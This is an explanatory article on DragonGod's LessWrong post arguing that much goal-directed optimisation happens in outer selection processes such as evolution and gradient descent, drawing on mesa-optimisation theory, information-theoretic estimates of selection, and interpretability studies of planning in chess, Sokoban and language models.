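# DragonGod's "Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves": does optimisation happen in the training process or in the trained mind?

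## What did the post claim, and what do its terms mean?

*Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* is a short essay about where goal-seeking behaviour comes from. DragonGod, a pseudonymous student of theoretical computer science, published it on 24 April 2023 on LessWrong, a forum with a long-running interest in the risks of AI. The essay concerns animals and people, whose abilities come from evolution, and neural networks, whose abilities come from training. Such systems often behave as though they had worked out what their actions would lead to. DragonGod claims that much of this working-out happens in the process that produced the system, not in the system while it acts. In one of the post's examples, a child avoids stubbing a toe because it hurts. The child doesn't estimate how an injured foot would affect the odds of having descendants, but evolution favoured ancestors who found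 such injuries painful.

The title uses "consequentialism" in a sense found in writing on AI, rather than its usual sense of a family of moral theories that judge acts by their results. *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many pages on AI alignment, defines it as selecting policies "on the basis of their predicted consequences". A policy is a system's overall rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. An agent that reasons this way chooses an action because it predicts a result that it prefers. The agent need not be moral, so the definition includes a burglar who studies a house before breaking in.

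The title reverses a line from Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, where Cassius tells Brutus that the fault "is not in our stars, But in ourselves, that we are underlings". DragonGod's "stars" are outer selection processes, which produce systems by keeping or strengthening whatever scores well on some measure, called the selection metric. For evolution, the metric is reproductive success. For a neural network, the outer process is gradient descent and the metric is usually the training loss, a number for how wrong the network's outputs are. Gradient descent adjusts the network's internal numbers step by step in whatever direction lowers the loss.

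### The maximiser

DragonGod was arguing against a particular picture of advanced AI, the expected utility maximiser. This is an agent with one fixed scale of value, U, that scores every possible outcome. For each available action *a* it multiplies the value of each outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Then it takes the action with the highest total. If it can have a certain 4 or an even chance of 10 or nothing, it gambles, because the gamble averages 5. For DragonGod, the arithmetic matters less than the fact that the agent uses the same scale for every choice it makes.

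Early writers on AI risk had a theoretical reason to picture advanced AI like this. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet a few conditions of consistency acts as if it were maximising expected utility. An agent that breaks the conditions can be exploited. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will keep paying a penny for each swap until the money runs out. Steve Omohundro, who wrote an influential early paper on the drives that AI systems might develop, reasoned that AIs would therefore seek to re-express their goals as a utility function. *AI prediction case study 5*, a LessWrong review of that paper, objects that the theorem does not directly imply this. The theorem shows what an inconsistent agent stands to lose, but not whether anything will push a real agent, which can only ever be approximately rational,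 all the way to consistency.

The picture was also convenient because it let people predict the behaviour of machines that nobody had built. For example, a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that values only the number of paperclips, would presumably make itself more intelligent if it could, since a more intelligent machine makes more paperclips. As Arbital points out, that inference assumes the machine can forecast the results of improving itself. In the post, DragonGod examines assumptions of this kind and asks how much forecasting a capable system really does.

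### Learned optimisation

The post takes its basic vocabulary from two earlier works. One of them, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), distinguishes what a system is good for from what it seeks. It defines a system as an optimiser only if the system internally searches through possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't show whether a system is an optimiser. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching and the cap does none.

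A neural network may be like the bottle cap, with a set of useful behaviours that training produced. But training could also produce a network that runs its own search, in which case there are two optimisers, the outer one and the learned one. Hubinger and colleagues call the learned one a mesa-optimiser (from the Greek for "below") and warn that its objective may differ from the selection metric. They offer evolution as a loose analogy. Plants carry out routines that evolution selected. Humans make plans, including for goals other than spreading their genes, and some decide not to have children.

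When would training produce a searcher? The paper has a toy model for this, which counts in bits of selection, a measure of how narrowly a process picks among possibilities. Each halving of the options is one bit, so keeping one in eight is three bits. Suppose the outer process has P bits to spend. It can spend some of them, f(*x*), on building a system able to apply *x* bits of its own search in every situation it meets, and the rest on tuning the system's behaviour directly. If there are N kinds of situation, each calling for a completely different policy, the direct tuning has to stretch over all of them, whereas the system can bring its own search to each one in full. The selection available per situation is then

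(P − f(*x*)) / N + *x*

Suppose, for illustration, that P is 1,000 and each bit of built-in search takes ten bits to produce. With two kinds of situation, pure tuning gives 500 bits for each and pure search gives 100, so tuning does better. With a hundred kinds, tuning gives only 10 bits for each, while search still gives 100. A varied world therefore favours systems that do their own searching. The paper acknowledges that many of the model's assumptions are questionable, and it notes a ceiling on *x*, because a running system has only so much computing power. DragonGod's argument depends heavily on that ceiling.

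Hubinger and colleagues had described the division of labour in DragonGod's title four years before the post. Many models of the time used vastly more computation in training than in inference, which means running the finished model to get outputs. For such models, they wrote, it seemed generally favourable for the training process to do most of the optimisation and leave behind a network of finely tuned rules of thumb. They named chess, Go and shogi as games where this approach was already failing. DragonGod added a stronger claim, that this division was almost unavoidable for goals pursued across a whole life in the real world.

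### Direct and amortised optimisation

The second source is *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a 2022 essay by Beren Millidge, who then worked at the AI safety company Conjecture. The essay borrows the distinction between direct and amortised optimisation from statistics, and chess is the easiest example of it.

One kind of chess program chooses each move by searching. It lists its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies and its own replies to those, then scores the positions at the ends of the branches. It plays the move that leads to the best position it can force, and searches again after the opponent replies. This is direct optimisation, which DragonGod calls mechanistic optimisation. Such a program needs only the rules and a lot of computation, and it can look further ahead if it has more time.

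Another kind is a neural network trained on millions of games. It receives a position and returns a move in a single pass, though nobody programmed it to compare continuations. Millidge calls this amortised optimisation because the work of collecting good answers and fitting the network to them is done at the start and spread over every later use. Given a situation *s*, a direct optimiser computes on the spot the action *a* that maximises some U(*s*, *a*). An amortised optimiser evaluates *f*(*s*), where *f* is a function that training fitted to many pairs of situations and good responses.

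Many systems do both. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used trained networks to suggest promising moves and judge positions, so its search had far fewer branches to explore. On Millidge's reading of the psychological literature, humans also do both, acting from habit when a task is familiar or their minds are busy, and planning when a problem is new and they have the energy. DragonGod, who summarised the essay in a 7 April 2023 post titled *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, preferred to treat the two kinds of optimisation as ends of a spectrum.

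A commenter on that summary complained that a "direct optimiser" sounded almost exactly like a mesa-optimiser. The two overlap, but direct optimisation covers any system that searches as it decides, including one whose engineers wrote the search by hand, while a mesa-optimiser is a searcher that training produced. In Millidge's terms, the worry about mesa-optimisers is that amortised training might produce a direct optimiser inside the network without anyone noticing.

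### The post's own distinctions

DragonGod's post adds two distinctions to these, the first between behavioural and mechanistic optimisation. A system optimises behaviourally if it reliably reaches unlikely states that score very high (or very low) on some simply stated objective, whatever goes on inside it. It optimises mechanistically if it searches through options and evaluates an objective, or its expected value, on them. The searching chess program does both, while a network that wins game after game without looking ahead would only optimise behaviourally.

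A behavioural definition of an optimiser has to limit which objectives are allowed, because otherwise anything can count as one. A rock perfectly achieves an objective that gives a positive score to whatever the rock does at each moment and a negative score to everything else. It also does as well as possible on an objective that scores every state of the world equally. DragonGod says that a definition is useless if it counts a rock as an optimising system, and excludes both objectives in a footnote. The objective must be "compactly specifiable", which excludes a list of everything the rock does, and "nontrivial", which excludes scoring every state equally. Hubinger and colleagues had met the same problem with their example of a bottle cap, which optimises perfectly for behaving like a bottle cap.

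The footnote does not exclude a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl, because the ball ends up at an extreme of a short, nontrivial function, its height. Excluding the ball depends on the requirement that the states reached be improbable, and the post does not specify what they must be improbable compared with.

The boundary of mechanistic optimisation is also unclear. Q-learning is a training method that estimates how much reward will follow each action in a given situation. The trained system then takes the action with the highest estimate, and it is debatable whether that counts as search. In one footnote, DragonGod treats systems that choose this way as mechanistic optimisers of their own estimates. In another, he uses the simplest version of Q-learning, which stores the estimates in a table, as the example of something that is merely the product of an optimisation process. Millidge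 classes Q-learning as amortised. The disagreement does little harm to the post's main claim, since picking the largest of a few stored numbers is very different from forecasting the future, but it would matter to anyone trying to count the optimisers in the world.

The argument depends more on the second distinction, between partial and total optimisation. Partial optimisation means searching or planning for particular tasks, such as finding a good chess move, solving a puzzle or arranging a trip. Search is one tool among others, and habit may well determine which tasks come up. In *Some Nuance on Learned Optimisation in the Real World*, a brief note on the same theme, DragonGod gives the example of planning a journey from London to Edinburgh, and denies having any objective that governs a whole lifetime the way the destination governs the trip.

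Total optimisation means choosing every action in a lifetime for its expected effect on fixed final goals. Someone who totally optimised for saving lives would eat, sleep, work and play only because, at that moment, each was the most tractable way to raise the expected number of lives saved. An expected utility maximiser acting in the real world would have to live like this. DragonGod holds that no feasible mind can, because it would take too much computation, but that evolution and gradient descent do something equivalent.

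"Equivalent" has to be read a little loosely, because the definition refers to actions and their expected consequences, and evolution neither acts nor expects anything. The sensible reading is that an outer selection process retains changes according to a single metric throughout, and needs no forecasts because it selects on actual outcomes.

### Drafts, renaming and reception

The post came late in a series of 2023 pieces in which DragonGod questioned the standard picture of dangerous AI. *Incentives and Selection*, published in February, was about what training and markets select for. In *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, published in March, DragonGod doubted that capable systems will maximise a single fixed utility function. *Is "Strong Coherence" Anti-Natural?* presented the same doubt as a question. The summary of Millidge followed, and the post on consequentialism appeared two and a half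 weeks after that.

The post began as a quick take, LessWrong's format for short informal notes, and DragonGod labelled even the finished version "thinking out loud". A first full version drew comments on 18 and 19 April. It used the words "local" and "global" for what the published text calls partial and total, which immediately confused readers. Gordon Seidoh Worley doubted that evolution, or anything else, performs true global optimisation, because the speed of light limits how fast information can travel. DragonGod replied that "global" meant only that all of a system's actions serve the same fixed goals. Abram Demski pointed out that the words already had settled meanings in the study of optimisation, where a local method makes step-by-step improvements from its current position, like a climber who always walks uphill, and a global method searches for the highest point overall.

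The objection was fair, because gradient descent is a textbook local method and was one of DragonGod's main examples of a "global" optimiser. DragonGod knew the standard usage, explained that the term came from the phrase "local objectives", and asked for better adjectives.

The central sentence changed too. A comment on the LessWrong page quotes the earlier version as saying that "most of the work" of mechanistic consequentialism happens in the outer selection process. The commenter disliked "work" as a measure because it rewards waste, and DragonGod answered that "work" meant bits of selection. The published text replaces "most" with "a lot" and puts "work" in quotation marks. This claim is much safer, and Hubinger and colleagues would hardly have disputed it. But the next line restores some of the boldness: "And it can't really be any other way." DragonGod concedes in a footnote that this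 is less true of humans, who no longer live in the surroundings they evolved in, but counts the selection of ideas and customs within a culture as another outer process.

DragonGod moved the post back to drafts for a few days to refine its concepts. Most of the improvements seemed to belong in a separate post, so the version republished on 24 April had changed less than planned. The separate post does not appear in a June 2026 listing of DragonGod's posts. In a comment under the republished version, DragonGod was "not satisfied with this post as is" but saw a "kernel of insight" in it and wanted something to link to. Readers also seem to have been lukewarm. In the same listing, the post has 7 points (LessWrong's tally of readers' votes) and 19 comments, several of them DragonGod's own replies. The summary of Millidge's essay had 52 points.

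## Why would selection manage what the selected mind cannot?

DragonGod opens *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* with a puzzle. Total optimisation in the real world takes so much computation, DragonGod holds, that the laws of physics rule it out. Yet evolution seems to manage it, since every part of every organism has a history of selection for reproductive success. DragonGod's answer is a list of advantages that outer selection processes have over the systems they produce. DragonGod doesn't number the steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

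1. No physically possible mind can choose every action in the real world by working out which one best serves a fixed goal.
2. Outer selection processes have far more computation and time than the systems they produce.
3. They also have an easier problem, because they score what actually happened and don't have to predict it.
4. They can therefore fit a system's whole behaviour to a single metric, which the system could not do for itself.
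5. So a lot of the work of matching actions to distant consequences happens in the outer process, and it could hardly be otherwise.

### What physics forbids

DragonGod had claimed in an earlier note that physics prevents any computer from finding the best actions for a non-trivial goal about the real world within the lifetime of the universe, leaving aside exotic possibilities such as paths through spacetime that loop back into their own past. Ten options at each of a hundred decisions give 10¹⁰⁰ possible courses of action, far more than the 10⁸⁰ or so atoms in the observable universe, and each course could turn out in many different ways. DragonGod makes an exception for simple environments such as tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, where total optimisation is more tractable.

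This argument is convincing for exact maximisation, but a chess program can beat every human without proving that its move is the best one. An agent could likewise compare the few options that look promising, estimate what each would lead to, and judge them all by one goal. It would make mistakes, but it would still be a total optimiser on DragonGod's definition, which only requires that each action be the most tractable way to raise the expected total. Physics allows such an agent, though it would be slow and need a lot of computation. DragonGod also makes this weaker claim later in the post, calling mechanistic consequentialism "an incredibly expensive way to do inference".

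The agent could also deliberate less by forming habits. A doctor who cared only about saving lives would not deliberate about shoelaces, because the time would be better spent on patients. So a mind can act mostly from habit and still have a single goal, if it formed the habits to serve that goal.

Evolution doesn't find the best possible organism, and gradient descent doesn't find the lowest possible loss. If a good approximation counts as success for them, it must also count for minds. The first step of the argument is therefore not enough on its own. The argument also depends on whether selection or the mind approximates better, and on the resources each needs.

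DragonGod was aware of part of this problem. In the same note, DragonGod was unsure whether mixed systems, which run mostly on learned habits and plan for particular tasks, come closer to maximising a simple utility function as they improve. If they do, we can infer little about how the best real systems will behave from the impossibility of a perfect maximiser.

### More computation and more time

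The first two advantages are simple. Developers train a model in a data centre full of specialised hardware, then have to run it at a price customers will pay, sometimes on a laptop or phone. Some train a small model for longer than would otherwise be efficient, because small models are cheaper to run. DragonGod gives Meta's LLaMA models as an example. Evolution draws on the whole population over many generations.

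A trained system has much less time and data to work with than its training process had. A self-driving car has a fraction of a second to react, while training runs already lasted months in 2023. DragonGod compares the trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) used in training with the few thousand in a single conversation.

These comparisons favour the outer process less than they seem to, because it has to spread its effort over every situation the system might meet, as in Hubinger and colleagues' toy model. A person with one hard decision can put all their effort into it. Time pressure varies too. A driver has to brake at once, but someone thinking of emigrating can take a year to decide, and DragonGod grants that people may wait longer for a chatbot's answer if it is much better. How large the gap in computation is for current AI systems is an empirical question.

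### The stubbed toe

To see the third advantage, suppose a child tried to avoid stubbing a toe by calculating how the injury would affect later reproduction. The child would have to estimate the chance of a fracture or an infection, then how a limp would affect running, working and making friends, and finally how all this would change the number of surviving children twenty or thirty years later. The answer would be a tiny difference between two very uncertain numbers, and the child would have to repeat the calculation at every step.

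Evolution produces the same caution without any of these estimates. Suppose, for illustration, that people who feel pain when they stub a toe leave 0.1% more surviving children than people who don't, and that their children inherit the difference. In a large population, the ratio of the first group to the second grows by 0.1% each generation. If one person in a hundred feels the pain at the start, ninety-nine in a hundred feel it after about 9,200 generations, even if nobody knows that the advantage exists. Pain also guards against cuts, burns and falls, so its total advantage is much larger than the advantage from protecting toes alone.

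DragonGod says that outer processes get the evaluation of consequences "for free". They don't have to predict consequences, but at 25 years a generation, the change in this example takes 230,000 years, and it happens through people dying early or having fewer children.

DragonGod also appeals to chaos, which limits how far ahead anyone can predict, however much computing power they have. Selection acts on actual outcomes, so it doesn't have to predict them, but this only partly avoids the limit. Suppose a child survives a flood because a stubbed toe kept them at home that day. Selection then favours whatever traits led to the injury. Over many lives such accidents cancel out, leaving the effects of regular consequences, such as infection. A mind with enough experience could learn those regularities too. Selection has the advantage of drawing on vastly more lives, but it has no special access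 to consequences that are unpredictable in principle.

Selection can also act only on outcomes that have already happened. A lethal dose of gamma radiation may not hurt at the time, because our ancestors never encountered strong sources of it and so pain never evolved to warn of them. People avoid such sources because they, or someone they trust, can predict the harm.

The third advantage is large for evolution but much smaller for AI systems when a goal takes years to reach. Evolution can select for effects that take a lifetime or more to appear, but DragonGod notes that machine-learning training generally has a fixed horizon. If a training episode lasts an hour, nothing that happens next year can affect the score. And when a language model learns to predict text, training scores only the probability it gave to the next token, not the effects of producing that token.

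### Does evolution fit the definitions?

DragonGod says that "optimisation" in the rest of the post will mean mechanistic optimisation, so the outer processes should search through options and evaluate an objective on them. Gradient descent arguably does this, since it computes the loss at every step. Evolution is harder to fit to the definition, because nothing in nature evaluates reproductive success. Mutation and mating produce variants, and those that leave more descendants become more common. If we said that the world does the evaluating, we would also have to say that a river evaluates routes to the sea.

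Evolution fits the definition of total optimisation only if we read it loosely and ignore the word "expected". It clearly meets the behavioural definition, since it reliably produces very improbable arrangements of matter that are good at reproducing.

This weakens the fourth step, which requires outer processes to do something that minds cannot. If evolution is a total optimiser only in its behaviour, then we should judge minds by their behaviour too, and an animal whose habits all serve reproduction would also qualify. So DragonGod hasn't shown that evolution performs a calculation too hard for any mind. The argument does support a more modest claim, that trial and error over many lives can produce behaviour that would take too much computation for any forecaster to work out in advance.

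In the final step, DragonGod says that it "can't really be any other way", and humans are the obvious difficulty. A footnote partly exempts them, but DragonGod ends it by doubting that "the statement" is true enough of humans to generalise to all intelligent systems. It is unclear whether "the statement" is that humans are an exception, in which case DragonGod is playing the exception down, or the main claim, in which case DragonGod is taking back much of what the post has just said.

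The strong wording still fails if culture counts as another outer process. People do keep customs that work without knowing why they work, but engineers also calculate the loads on a bridge before they build it, and so reject most of the faulty designs before construction. If this counts as outer selection because good designs spread, then one person comparing three plans counts too, and no example could show the claim to be false.

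### How many bits does evolution select?

In the comments, the LessWrong user tailcalled, who disliked "work" as a measure, also doubted that evolution does much of it. Tailcalled wrote that evolution does a smallish number of bits per generation, and that a person could do orders of magnitude more in a day.

Another user, TekhneMakre, replied that selection can be strong. If only one organism in 2ⁿ reaches maturity, selection supplies *n* bits in a generation. Tailcalled then estimated the total for humans. Child mortality of about 50% gives 1 bit, and picking the best of 100 million sperm gives 26.5. Another 10 come from an extreme case TekhneMakre had suggested, in which one man in 1,024 fathers all the children. These add up to 37.5 bits per generation, which tailcalled doubled to 75 to allow for omissions such as failed pregnancies. A programmer who writes 1,000 lines of code a day,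 at 75 bits or more per line, would produce at least a thousand times that in a day.

TekhneMakre thought even 75 bits was far too high, and that people who call evolution slow mean something like 1 to 5 bits per generation. But TekhneMakre added that evolution's test is much harder to pass, because a whole organism has to succeed in a complex environment. TekhneMakre argued that nobody can do 75 bits of selection in a day when selecting for mind designs that will produce intelligence. Tailcalled agreed that the distinction was important. DragonGod suggested that an animal might select many bits in a day while evolution explains the durable effects, but wondered whether this was a confused way to talk. DragonGod later said that part of the original framing had been confused.

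Both of tailcalled's totals count things that aren't selection for the relevant goal. The fastest sperm doesn't necessarily carry the genes for the most successful adult, and childhood deaths contribute to selection only to the extent that they depend on inherited differences. The information in a line of code measures how hard the line would be to guess, not how many alternatives the programmer tested. By that standard, a dividing human cell would write far more information than the programmer, because it copies billions of DNA letters at up to two bits each. The thousandfold advantage therefore compares information written with selection achieved, which are different quantities.

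### What population genetics says

Low estimates for evolution go back a long way. The population geneticist Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, derived the rate at which genetic information accumulates, *H*, from the substitutional load, *L*, which is the fitness a population gives up while a better gene variant replaces an older one:

*H* = *L* / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 *L*

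Kimura's estimate of 0.199 for *L* gives a rate of about 0.29 bits per generation. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), he defined the information as the negative logarithm of the probability that the same genes would have come together by chance. Both papers put the total gain since the start of the Cambrian, 500 million years ago, at around 10⁸ bits, which fits the rate if a generation lasts about a year.

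Readers of LessWrong probably knew a similar figure from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk. In the 2007 essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky argued that if two parents have sixteen children and only two survive, selection can provide at most 3 bits of information. For mammals, Yudkowsky estimated about 1 bit per generation, shared by the entire gene pool. A simulation written to check the essay's arguments did not match them. Yudkowsky then withdrew the calculation of how much meaningful DNA selection can maintain, but kept the estimate of a few bits per generation.

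In a comment on that essay, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson drew a distinction that would have helped in the later dispute. If a program grows mostly at random and its author can choose a bit only *K* times, then in one sense the finished program contains at most *K* bits of meaningful information. But the chosen bits interact with the random ones, so far more than *K* bits may do something useful.

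The more recent work suggests that the old limits were too strict. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, measure information by how far selection moves a population from where chance alone would have taken it. They prove that the gain in one generation can be no larger than

*k* × *N* × *C*

Here *N* is the population size, and *k* is 2 for sexual reproduction if selection acts on the choice of both parents. *C* is the cost of selection, a measure in bits of how unequally the members of the population reproduce. If half of all children die for genetic reasons and the rest reproduce equally, *C* is exactly 1, the same as tailcalled's bit for child mortality. The gain from selection can be thousands of times greater than that bit, because *C* is multiplied by *N*.

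Selection manages this by acting weakly on many genes at once. In one simulation by Hledík and colleagues, a population of 40 had 1,000 sites where a better variant was possible, and selection favoured each one only slightly. Each site carried less than a tenth of a bit, but together they held 88 bits, with only about 0.001 bits of selection per generation. Strong selection is far less efficient. If only the carriers of one new variant may reproduce, the variant takes over at once, but each unit of selection yields only one bit, because much of the selection goes into making the variant spread quickly.

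For a population of 10,000 and a cost of 0.03, the bound is 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that would be enough to specify a tenth of the human genome, though Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that this happened. Some selection was probably strong, and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains. So TekhneMakre's 1 to 5 bits may be a fair guess at the usual rate, but it isn't the maximum. Tailcalled's objection to counting "work" also seems stronger than his or her arithmetic, since the same amount of selection can achieve much more in some cases than in others.

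### The same question for AI

In AI, the closest counterpart to selection on actual outcomes is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that each score provides little information. A pass or fail provides at most one bit, and only if the model passes about half the time. The model may generate 10,000 tokens for that one score, or a million on the longest tasks. Ord estimates that ordinary training on text provides about 3 bits per token.

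The total amount of information is correspondingly small. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, counts 5.3 million attempts in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, and so 5.3 million bits. By tailcalled's estimate, a programmer would write that much in ten weeks. Yet in the company's experiments, this kind of training taught models to check their work and backtrack from mistakes.

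A large improvement can require very few bits. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) took a model with more than seven billion adjustable numbers and let reinforcement learning change only 13, which occupy 208 bits. The model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 76% to 91%. When they trained 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions instead, accuracy reached only 83%. 208 bits are too few to teach a model the mathematics it needs for these problems. The model could already do most of what they required, and may have seen similar ones in its earlier training, so a small change in the right place was enough.

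In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), Millidge, whose distinction between direct and amortised optimisation DragonGod had borrowed, offers an explanation close to TekhneMakre's. Text prediction supplies many bits, but most of them concern incidental details of wording, while the single bit from a pass or fail concerns what the developers want. Millidge points out that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, token by token, provides far more information than reinforcement learning but works less well. Millidge also thinks reinforcement learning depends on a strong starting model, because it can make a precise change of a few bits but could not teach a language from scratch.

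The bits that training leaves in a model are also available every time the model is used, whereas a search made during one attempt usually helps only with that attempt. DragonGod's remark about durable effects may refer to this difference. On one hard problem, a model might do more selecting than its training did if we count training once, but much less if we count training again each time the model runs. DragonGod never said which count was meant, so we can't tell whether "most" of the work happens in the outer process. The published wording, "a lot", doesn't depend on that choice.

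## Do trained AI systems search and plan for themselves?

DragonGod wrote about the language models of early 2023, which began answering at once and could take in a few thousand tokens of context. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. These models usually do better when they have more tokens to think with. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found such gains for models from Anthropic and OpenAI on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

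A language model produces one token per pass through its network, and each pass has a fixed number of steps. But the model reads its earlier tokens on every later pass, so it can use them as scratch paper. It can try an approach, notice that it fails, go back and try another. If it judges these attempts against some objective, it is searching, even on DragonGod's strict definition. In a 2022 footnote to *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge described prompting a model to reason step by step as a way to elicit very basic planning.

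This is partial optimisation, because the search starts with a user's question and stops at the answer. But it means AI models now do much more of their own searching than they did when DragonGod wrote the post.

### How much computation goes into an answer?

A rough calculation shows how far this closes the gap between training and use. To produce one token, a model does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each of its parameters (its adjustable numbers). Training on a token takes about six, because working out how to adjust the parameters costs roughly twice as much as running the model. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, this gives:

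Training: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A million-token answer: 2 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10⁶ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations

Training takes 45 million times as much computation as producing the answer, even though the answer is longer than most novels. The formula leaves out the computation needed to look back over earlier tokens, which grows with the length of the text. Including it might multiply the computation for an answer this long by ten in a typical design, but training would still take millions of times more.

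The comparison changes if we add up the model's computation for all its users. Use takes as much computation as training did after about 45 trillion tokens, three times the amount of training text. The ratio is the same for a model of any size, because training takes six operations per parameter for each token and use takes two. If ten million people each used 10,000 tokens a day, the model would reach that total in about 15 months.

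DragonGod's argument against total optimisation depends on a single decision having only a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, because a total optimiser has to work out each action at the time. DragonGod's claim that "a lot" of the work happens in training is about bits of selection, which a comparison of computation doesn't count. If the claim were about computation, it would depend on total use, and a popular model could eventually do more computing for its users than its training required.

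Even for a single decision, the figure of 45 million is a little misleading, because training covers every subject at once. A million-token answer takes as much computation as training on about 330,000 tokens, or roughly three novels. If the training text contains less than that about some unusual problem, the model may spend more computation on the problem when it answers than it did in training. The comparison is crude, since a model also learns useful things from text on other subjects, but it suggests that thinking at length is most valuable for new and difficult problems. After talking to DragonGod, a commenter on *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* similarly came to think that a powerful AI would probably use rules of thumb for most decisions and explicit thought for novel ones.

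### Looking ahead in chess

Written reasoning is easy to observe, but a network might also search within a single pass, without writing anything down. Millidge thought this would be difficult because search usually needs repetition and branching, and most networks in 2022 had a fixed number of layers and no way to loop back. Millidge was quite uncertain, though, and thought larger or better-designed networks might be able to do it.

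In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found an early but modest counterexample. They studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a hand-written search. They removed the search and kept the network, which suggests a move for a given position in a single pass through 15 layers. The network alone still plays very well, with a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

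The researchers wanted positions where looking ahead would matter, so they started with 900,000 puzzles and discarded those that a weaker network could solve or that Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500. While Leela was solving these, they replaced its internal activity at one square and one layer with activity from a slightly altered position, and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the correct move.

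One important square was where the player's following move would land, after the opponent's reply. Replacing the activity there had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square where the immediate move lands, replacing the activity at the most sensitive of the other 61 squares was equivalent to cutting it to about 37%. Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to read the following move from the network's activity. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random parameters.

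So the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. That is look-ahead, but it isn't necessarily search, because Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play. They also chose puzzles where look-ahead was especially likely, so the results don't show how often the network relies on it. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Cruz also found evidence that it considers several sequences of moves, though this varied a lot with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that even when a chess network looks ahead, habits learned in training can override the result.

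Leela's training is also relevant to DragonGod's argument, because this version learned to imitate the results of tree searches run by an earlier version. Training amortised those searches, but the resulting network also does some lookahead of its own.

### Planning in Sokoban

The evidence for planning is stronger in Sokoban, a puzzle game where the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box back, so one careless push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning. Nobody gave it a planning procedure or an explicit model of how its moves would change the board. But its network had loops, which ran three rounds of computation before each move and carried its internal state over to the next move.

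Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, from the activity at each square, whether the agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at once. In some levels the agent first formed an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before it started, its plans became more accurate.

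They then tested whether the agent used these plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the agent's internal activity to favour the long one. Changes concerning the agent's own path made it take the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. Changes concerning a box's path worked in 56% to 81% of cases. Random changes of a similar size worked no more than 34% of the time on average.

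This is good evidence that training alone can produce a planner. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mostly from examples the researchers inspected by eye. Sokoban is also unusually well suited to planning, because the agent sees the whole board and every move has a predictable result. Bush and colleagues say it remains an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

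The agent also doesn't contradict DragonGod's claim about total optimisation, because DragonGod had already made an exception for simple environments like this one. The agent only ever solves levels, so planning for the task is almost the same as planning for its whole lifetime.

Millidge's expectation also holds up fairly well. The Sokoban agent has the loops that Millidge thought would help, although Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a more ordinary network too. Leela looks several moves ahead without loops, but a conventional chess engine examines many thousands of positions before it moves. A fixed number of layers evidently allows some search, but these experiments haven't found the powerful kind that Millidge doubted.

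### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Language models deal with a much more varied world than a game board. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it complete the couplet. It wrote a second line about hunger that ended with "rabbit".

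Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept. This suggests that the model considered possible rhymes before writing the line, rather than writing most of it and then looking for a rhyme. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. In 25 other poems, they artificially activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the next line with the chosen word in 70% of cases.

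Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their tools missed some of the plans. They say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they present are successes. So the couplets show that the model can plan a line, but not that it usually does.

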